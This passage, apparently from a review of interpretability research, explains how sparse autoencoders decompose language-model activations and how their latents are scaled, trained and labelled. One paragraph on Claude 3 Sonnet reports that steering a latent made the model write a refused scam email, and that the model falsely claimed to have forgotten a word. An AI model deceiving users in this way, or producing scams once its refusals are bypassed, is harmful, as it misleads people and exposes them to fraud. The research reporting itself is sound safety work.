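The rater could give an extra point if the effects that did not fit were clearly weaker than those that did. The rater looked at weak and medium activations as well as strong ones, because the top examples alone can mislead. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for latents, taken over separate ranges of activation, was 12.

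The difference is large, but it comes from one person's ratings of 162 units. The scale also favours narrow units, because an accurate but general description loses points for not being specific.

Latents also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude 2 labelled each unit and then predicted its activations on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for latents. It also used the labels to predict whether a unit would make a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

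At least half of the passages in the activation test were chosen because they activated the latent or contained the token most associated with it. When the team reweighted the results to match how rarely latents fire in ordinary text, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 is hard to predict from any label, since even a few false alarms will outnumber the real activations. Still, predicting a latent on ordinary text is much harder than the main scores suggest.

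Finally, the team trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for matching latents. The Arabic latent's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its closest match. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

### Are the latents the model's own features?

Both studies found units that are easier to label than the alternatives they tried, at least in some layers. This does not establish that these units are the features the model itself uses, and Bricken and colleagues did not claim that they are. They remained agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

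One problem is that sparsity can make units easier to label, whatever its source. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a limited number of neurons can be active at once. Another model that used labels to predict when these neurons fire was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for neurons in an equally wide model without the limit. (This also suggests that Bricken's team gave up on sparse neurons too early.) These neurons are part of the model, but an SAE imposes sparsity from outside, after training, and could therefore produce well-labelled units that the model does not have.

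As a test, Bricken's team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Claude's median score for predicting latents' activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them trivial to label. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the human ratings also favoured the trained model.

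*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings the label scores for trained and random models were similar, and the random models' latents again tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. A random model has learned nothing about language, so a good label score alone is not evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. The kind of latent is more informative, because the later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models but not in random ones.

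Labels also describe when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, rather than the decoder direction, which is the supposed feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping each decoder vector within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The label test was right 87% of the time for these latents and 90% for those of ordinary SAEs. The constrained directions were not entirely random, since 37 degrees leaves considerable room to learn. But if the learned directions were the reason for the good labels, the constraint should have lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points.

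The latents' effects on the model's output are better evidence. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the SAE is trained without information about what the rest of the model does with the activations, so the Arabic latent's promotion of Arabic characters cannot be an artefact of how the SAE divided up its data. In the shuffled model, Claude's predictions of which tokens a latent would promote were no better than chance. This is good evidence that the model uses many of the latents' directions.

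Passing the output test does not show that the features are the units in which the model computes. Suppose we took the neurons' average activations over all Arabic text and subtracted their average over all other text. In a one-layer model that predicts Arabic well, the resulting direction would probably promote Arabic characters too, whether or not the model treats "Arabic script" as one thing. The model could have one feature here, or several, or a division that does not correspond to any list of separate features.

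The SAEs for the two language models have matching latents, which are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. But both models were trained on the same text and both SAEs used the same loss, so the matches could also come from a pattern in the data or a consistent bias of the method.

The loss itself gives a reason to expect such a bias, because it is lower for shorter descriptions, and the shortest description of an activation need not be the one the model uses. If the first two features in the plane often occur together, the SAE can represent them with their two latents. With λ = 0.4, it does best by setting each to 0.6, for a loss of 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. With a fourth latent pointing along their sum, it could set that latent alone to 0.8, for a loss of 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. Training would therefore favour a latent for the combination, which might well get an excellent label. Bricken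 and colleagues suspected something like this when they found separate latents for "the" in many different contexts, though they thought the model probably does represent some of these combinations.

They also saw latents divide into more specific ones as the dictionary grew. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly as they varied λ. If there were one correct set of features, one might expect reconstruction to become suddenly much worse beyond some value of λ, as it did in Conjecture's artificial data. Cunningham's team took the smooth curve as some evidence against a single correct decomposition, but noted that confirming this would take many more experiments.

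The dictionaries also didn't capture everything in the activations. Replacing one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. In the one-layer model, the 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. These percentages are measured against a baseline of 0% for a model with no MLP output. Bricken's team warned that this baseline is generous, since a language model trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similar figures.

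Even a good reconstruction would not establish which features are real. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and others very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

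In 2023 the mood was more optimistic. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, which announced Bricken's results, described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". The engineering was hard. The team estimated that an SAE with 100 latents for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model had.

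## 2024: scaling sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, two companies reported SAEs for models that the public was using. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) described an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, for OpenAI's GPT-4.

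Both teams worked on the residual stream at a single layer. Anthropic chose the middle layer, where it expected to find abstract features. It preferred the residual stream partly because its vectors are shorter than those of the MLP layer and so need less compute. OpenAI chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to contain many features but before the model specialises in predicting the next token.

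### The cost of one dictionary

Neither company has published the width of its model, so suppose that the residual stream has 8,192 dimensions and the dictionary 16 million latents. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which gives

2 × 8,192 × 16,000,000 ≈ 262 billion parameters

for one layer, about 175 times as many as in the whole of GPT-2 XL. During training, the hardware has to hold each parameter, its gradient and the two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps. At four bytes per number this comes to about 4.2 terabytes, far more than one processor can hold. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts.

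The training data are also large. Storing 40 billion activations at two bytes per number takes

40,000,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 655 terabytes.

The alternative is to discard the activations and run the language model again for every new SAE. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of SAEs at Google DeepMind for *Gemma Scope*. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

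A straightforward training run needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 10²² in total in this example. Gao and colleagues avoided most of these operations. If only 32 latents are active on a token, the decoder needs only 32 of its 16 million columns, and almost all the gradients are zero. The encoder still has to compute every latent's dot product to find the active ones. That step is about a sixth of the original work, so the method can reduce the total by at most a factor of six.

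### Latents that never fire

Much of this effort can go into latents that do nothing. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, but only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE, which used them.

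They used two countermeasures. At the start of training, they pointed each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector, so that every latent began by detecting the direction it would write. (Training could then move the two apart.) They also added a second loss for the dead latents. The SAE first reconstructs *x* as x̂ in the ordinary way, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. It then reconstructs this error as ê, using only dead latents, typically the 512 that come closest to firing. The full loss is

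‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) × ‖e − ê‖²

The second term gives the dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the working latents miss, until they are useful enough to fire on their own. It adds about 10% to the training compute.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, rarely encountered dead latents and used no such loss. They began training with 4,096 latents active on each token and lowered the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run, so more latents could learn early on.

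A dead latent is hard to distinguish from one that detects a very rare concept. A latent that correctly detected something mentioned once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead. Gao and colleagues note that their second loss keeps adjusting any latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens, so the lowest frequency a latent can settle at is roughly one firing per 10 million tokens.

### Four replacements for the L1 penalty

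Templeton and colleagues still used the L1 penalty to train the largest dictionary of 2024, though they believed that the shrinkage it causes significantly harmed their results. Other teams replaced the penalty in four ways.

Suppose three latents, before any sparsity rule applies, have the values 5, 0.3 and 0.2 on token A and 4, 3 and 2 on token B, and that the 0.3 and 0.2 are only interference. A plain ReLU keeps all six values, including the interference.

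Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024, use one calculation to decide whether a latent is on and another to set its strength. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the formulas:

g = W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate

f = step(g) × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The step function is 1 where g is positive and 0 elsewhere. The loss has three terms:

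‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of ReLU(g)) + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

The middle term penalizes only the gate values g, so it does not lower the strengths in f. The last term is necessary because a step function is flat and gives the gate no gradient, so the penalty alone would close every gate. This term trains the gate values to reconstruct *x* by themselves, as x̂_g. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values do not distort the dictionary.

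TopK, the rule that Gao and colleagues used, is simpler. The SAE keeps the *k* largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty to shrink the strengths of active latents. To check this, the researchers froze the set of active latents and searched for strengths that would reconstruct the activations better. In ReLU SAEs the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, but in TopK SAEs they were not. TopK also lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, whereas with L1 they have to try different values of λ to get the number they want.

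The right value of *k* is still unknown, and a poor choice can make TopK miss most features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50. TopK also allows every token the same number of latents. In the example, *k* = 2 keeps 5 and 0.3 on token A, although the 0.3 is only interference. On token B it keeps 4 and 3 but drops another value that is needed.

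JumpReLU lets the number vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a learned threshold θ and penalised the number of active latents instead of their strength:

f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A threshold of 1 keeps 5 on token A and 4, 3 and 2 on token B. This rule avoids shrinkage. For a feature of strength *g* that occurs alone, a latent with activation *a* now gives a loss of (g − a)² + λ, which is lowest when a = g, whereas the L1 penalty gave a = g − λ/2. Turning the latent on reduces the loss only if g² is greater than λ, so weak features are lost while strong ones keep their full strength.

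A tiny change in the threshold usually changes neither the set of active latents nor the loss, so the threshold gets no gradient. *Jumping Ahead* uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient based on values within a narrow band around the threshold. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide band made the estimate biased and the reconstructions worse, while a very narrow band made it so noisy that the thresholds did not train at all.

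BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), avoids this difficulty by applying TopK to a whole batch of tokens, keeping the *k* × B largest values across a batch of B tokens. With *k* = 2 and a batch of two, it keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, the same values that the JumpReLU threshold keeps. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so that a token's latents don't depend on which other texts are in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used BatchTopK.

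All four rules reconstruct activations better than the L1 penalty does with the same number of active latents, but none is clearly the best. Gao and colleagues found TopK comparable to Gated SAEs, and *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU reconstructs activations better than either on Gemma 2 9B. BatchTopK improves on TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its results against JumpReLU as mixed.

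There is less evidence that the new rules make latents easier to understand. Lieberum and colleagues report little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs in human ratings or automated label tests. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings of 768 latents showed no significant difference between TopK and the L1 penalty, although TopK used about 50 active latents per token instead of 150. These ratings covered only each latent's strongest activations, so they could have missed an improvement in the weak ones. Gao and colleagues did find such an improvement when they described latents by simple token patterns. The patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as much of the latents' firing under TopK as under ReLU, with slightly more false alarms.

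### Inside Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known latent in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation in every language.

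The researchers then set the latent to ten times its highest observed value while Claude answered questions, and the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This confirms that the latent's direction promotes the concept in its label.

A latent for errors in code went through a more varied set of tests. It fired when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", in Python, C and Scheme, but not when the same misspelling appeared in English directions. It also fired on division by zero and other invalid operations, so a label such as "misspellings" would have explained only some of its activity. With the latent set to three times its maximum activation, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. With the latent at minus five times its maximum, the model responded to a faulty program with the result that a correct one would have produced.

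The latents could also help explain how the model reached an answer. Given "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Sonnet predicts "Sacramento". The researchers removed each active latent in turn to see which ones did most to make "Sacramento" more likely than "Albany". The top five were latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which correspond to the steps a person might take. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Removing latents that are already active at their normal strength gives better evidence of how the model normally works than raising them to ten times their maximum. However, the researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less informative results.

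The Lakers and California latents were important in this case but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation, so a list of the most active latents would have missed both. Neurons would not have been a substitute either, since 82% of a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Anthropic was especially interested in latents related to safety, and found some for security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors in code, flattery, secrecy, treacherous turns and biological weapons. Steering had the expected effects. Setting a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum activation made Claude write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Setting a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the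 word and explain that it could not forget it.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into such latents. Any wide-ranging training text will mention liars and killer robots, and representing deception is different from deceiving. They thought studying when the latents become active would be more informative, and said their work had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

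### Dictionaries that outsiders could use

Claude and GPT-4 are private models. OpenAI published a website for browsing the GPT-4 latents, but nobody outside the company could run the SAE on new text or change an activation and observe the result. OpenAI also released its training code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small to make such experiments possible.

Two larger collections then appeared for newer open models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Llama Scope, from He and colleagues at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, followed in October with 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

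| Source | Model | Where in the model | Latents per dictionary | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | L1 penalty |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths through | Up to 16 million | TopK |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer of 2B and 9B | 16,384 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
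| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention, MLP and residual stream, every layer | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK, then a fixed threshold |

With SAEs for every layer, outsiders could follow a feature through the model or trace how features in one layer affect those in another. They could also compare dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer. In a dictionary with 131,072 latents, for example, He et al. found one that fires only on Brexit. The closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a latent for historical movements in general. In this case, at least, the larger dictionary did more than combine the latents of the smaller ones.

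The collections also worked on models other than the ones they were trained on. Most of the SAEs were trained on base models, which only continue text, but people mostly use versions trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained on the base model disturbed predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model itself. Llama Scope's SAEs also transferred well, except in the last layer. The collections now have successors for newer models, such as Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as covering the whole Gemma 3 family.

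Lieberum and colleagues' release came with a list of open problems, including whether SAEs find a model's true concepts and whether they improve on fair baselines in practical tasks. Outside researchers could now work on both questions without paying to train SAEs themselves.

### Rare concepts

Within a year, researchers had ways to reduce the engineering problems of dead latents, storage and wasted computation. Covering a model's rarer concepts was a different kind of problem. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

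To find out what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, "Scaling Monosemanticity" tested between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Sonnet labelled the five most active latents for each name, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. A dictionary usually had a latent for common names and lacked one for rare names. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, or roughly once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million working latents.

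By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion working latents. At a width of 8,192, the SAE would have about 16 trillion parameters. It would also need more data, since each concept has to appear often enough for the SAE to learn it. If the data must grow in proportion to the dictionary, reaching concepts ten times rarer takes 100 times the computation. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the tokens needed to finish training grew more slowly, as the number of latents to the power 0.65. At that rate, the computation would increase about 45 times, but they expect the trend to break down for very large dictionaries.

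Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training Claude took. A more efficient algorithm would reduce the computation, but researchers would still have no way to know when a dictionary was complete.

An SAE can represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether a concept's chance of getting its own latent depends on how rare it is in the SAE's training data or in Claude's, because the two contain similar text. If the SAE's data is the limit, researchers could train it on more text about the subjects they care about. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which this kind of specialised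 sampling improved access to rare concepts. The method only helps when researchers know which rare concepts to look for.

### Unexplained error

The SAEs also left part of every activation unexplained. Anthropic's three dictionaries had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token and captured at least 65% of the variance. To predict how much larger dictionaries would help, Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error with *n* latents, of which *k* are active:

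error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The number of latents appears only in the first term. With 32 active latents, the formula gives:

| Latents | First term | Second term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
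| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Doubling the dictionary lowers the first term by about 11%, so halving that term takes about 71 times as many latents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similarly slow improvement for SAEs trained on vectors that summarise whole texts. The second term in the GPT-4 formula does not fall as the dictionary grows, and increasing the active latents from 32 to 128 lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.18.

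Gao and colleagues had not expected such an error floor, because a large enough SAE could reconstruct everything by giving each activation its own latent. They suggest that activations may contain components with little or no structure. In a test on random noise with 768 dimensions, doubling the dictionary reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2's activations, so a noisy component would look almost like a fixed floor over the range of sizes they tried. If this is right, some of the error may contain no features to find. But the error could also contain structure that an SAE cannot represent. Later studies examined this possibility.

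When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% when measured against zeroed activations, the baseline that Bricken's team had called generous. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

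Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error less than it did for smaller models. OpenAI said that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

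## 2024–2026: labelling millions of features and testing the labels

The dictionaries of 2024 had millions of unlabelled latents. Language models could label them cheaply, but testing the labels was expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 70B label each latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with marks on the tokens that activated the latent. They put the cost of labelling at $200 per million latents. This looks low, since the passages alone would cost over $400 at the per-token price implied by their estimates for testing.

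Simulation, in which a judge predicts the activation on every token, costs far more. Testing each label on 100 passages takes about 105,000 input tokens per latent, or $36,000 per million latents with Llama 70B as the judge. That price is for a cheaper version of simulation that requires the probabilities the judge assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Providers of the best closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have to write out its predictions token by token, which would cost about $2.2 million per million latents. At that price, testing labels for the 16 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $35 million.

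Huang and colleagues had pointed out that simulation can also give a high score to an overly broad label. EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A judge given the label "the word 'stop'" could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation.

### Five cheaper tests

Paulo and colleagues mostly test whether a label predicts when a latent fires, not how strongly. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting when it fires accounts for most of its behaviour.

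In detection, the judge receives the label and five shuffled passages and decides which passages fit, without having to find the token on which the latent fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For a label about positions in American football, marking "tight end" is correct and marking "about" is wrong.

Embedding scoring replaces the judge with a small model of 400 million parameters that converts the label and the passages into vectors. The score is the probability that a passage on which the latent fires lies closer to the label than one on which it does not. In surprisal scoring, a language model predicts each passage twice, once after the label and once after the stand-in "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should improve the predictions more for passages on which the latent fires than for the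 others.

Intervention scoring tests labels for a latent's effects. The researchers steer the model with the latent and let it write, then compute

score = average log p(label | steered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives the label after reading the text. Steering strongly enough can make almost any direction produce something easy to describe, so they compare latents only at equal strength, which they measure by how far the steering moves the model's next-token probabilities.

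| Test | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | – | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 | $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 | not given |

The correlations with simulation cover 800 labels, but those with human ratings cover only 81. Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both mainly test whether the label picks out the right tokens.

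The same label can score very differently on different tests. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on words such as "is", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge accepted "is" when the word was marked, but the label was too vague to predict which passages would activate the latent. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could not predict which parts of an address activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

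### Which passages to use

The label depends on which passages the explainer is given. Given one latent's strongest activations, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given passages from across the latent's whole range of activation, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. The wider sample produced a worse label for another latent, a vague one about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the label about food and leftovers based on its strongest passages.

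On average, sampling from the whole range of activations gave better scores. OpenAI's team had found in 2023 that including weaker activations lowered the scores, but many of its test passages came from the top of the range. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not show the advantage of the wider sample.

The passages on which the latent does not fire are just as important. Suppose the "stop" latent has the label "telling someone to stop or carry on". The judge gets 9 of 10 activating passages right and 7 of 10 random ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is

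(0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80

Now replace the random passages with near misses such as "please stop here", on which the latent does not fire. The label fits many of these too, so the judge gets only 4 of 10 right, and the score falls to

(0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65

Both tests use the same label, but random passages rarely contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest using latents with similar decoder vectors to find near misses. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) credits Ma and colleagues (2025) with formalising detection's bias towards broad labels and with proposing negatives that are similar in meaning.

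Balanced accuracy also weights the two groups equally, but latents rarely fire on ordinary text, so this judge's false alarms there would far outnumber the real activations.

### Labels based on effects

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its label based on activating inputs scored only 0.6 on detection. Across the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

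*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Neither the inputs nor the effect on outputs would give an adequate label alone, but together they suggest that the latent is about trade wars and bidding wars.

They tried two ways to label effects. The first, VocabProj, takes the latent's decoder vector *d* and computes

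token scores = W_U × LayerNorm(d)

where W_U is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into a score for each token. The explainer then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, holds the latent at a high value, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

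The researchers tested labels for about 12,000 latents and neurons in four models. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers had the model under study write text while they steered the unit, and again while they steered each of two random units. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

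Labels written from activating passages did better on the input test, and labels written from effects did better on the output test, by up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 it improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the label written from effects was more general, for another 23% the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

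Output labels also helped to activate apparently dead latents. The team took 1,850 latents in Gemma 2 2B that were listed as never firing on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. They used the output labels and tokens to create about 1,600 prompts for each latent. Of the latents in the residual stream, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the latents that fired needed only a single token after the marker that begins a text. Such prompts are not ordinary text, so it remains unclear whether these latents do anything useful in practice.

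*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) suggests why VocabProj works less well in early layers. Its method uses only the weights, without any text or explainer. Comparing a latent's encoder vector with every token's embedding shows which tokens would activate it, and multiplying its decoder vector by W_U shows which tokens it promotes. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early latents recognise a coherent group of tokens but hardly any promote one, while more than half of the latents in the last layer promote one. An output label for an early latent may therefore be uninformative because the latent's role is to recognise the current word.

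Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its ten leading tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2's latents meet all three conditions on the output side. This share depends on the thresholds, which they set so that half the latents in one layer would meet each condition. The distinction between semantic and non-semantic latents has stronger support. They removed latents one at a time and measured the change in the score of the token each latent most promotes. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger for the semantic latent than for a non-semantic latent of matched size that fired on the same token. Non-semantic latents may still have a role, for example in directing attention in the next layer.

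A label can accurately describe what triggers a latent but poorly predict the effect of steering with it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest passages contain disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they added the latent's direction at about a third of the length of a typical residual-stream vector, the model began to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving more disclaimers. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

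Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a clearer result. When the researchers subtracted its direction, the model stopped giving disclaimers and began to speak as a collective "we", but the label would suggest only the first change. The researchers screened 50 Qwen latents and found no other coherent switch in voice, partly because the text had already broken down at the strengths that changed the voice. The study shows that a label can miss an effect like this, but not how often it happens.

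It also casts doubt on how researchers check steered text for breakdown. The usual detectors, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Output tests need a better check, because a judge may match a label to text that is little more than a few repeated words.

### Trained explainers and agents

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained language models specifically to label neurons and to simulate them, which means predicting their activations from a label. GPT-4o-mini first wrote many labels for each neuron, using different selections of the passages that activated it most strongly. A version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained as the simulator, scored the labels on other passages. The team then trained GPT-4o-mini as an explainer on the highest-scoring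 label for each of 2,000 neurons.

Writing several labels for a feature helps because their quality varies so much. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The label that scored 0.01 mentioned technical information, while the one that scored 0.86 listed fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB". The gains from additional attempts shrink quickly, but the original GPT-4o-mini needed 150 attempts to match what a version trained to write labels achieved with 50.

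On 100 random neurons, the best of 25 automated labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who wrote about three labels per neuron and could see how each scored. With an untrained simulator, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34, so they depended heavily on the simulator, though the automated labels still did better. Most of the test passages were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. Labelling both the positive and the negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

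*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports some evidence that, after a little fine-tuning, models describe their own features better than other models do, including more capable ones.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests labels automatically on new text. GPT-5 proposes four explanations from the ten passages that activate a unit most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the unit, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Neuronpedia had labelled one unit in Qwen3-4B as negative contractions ending in "n't". "Won't" and "don't" did not activate the unit, so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't".

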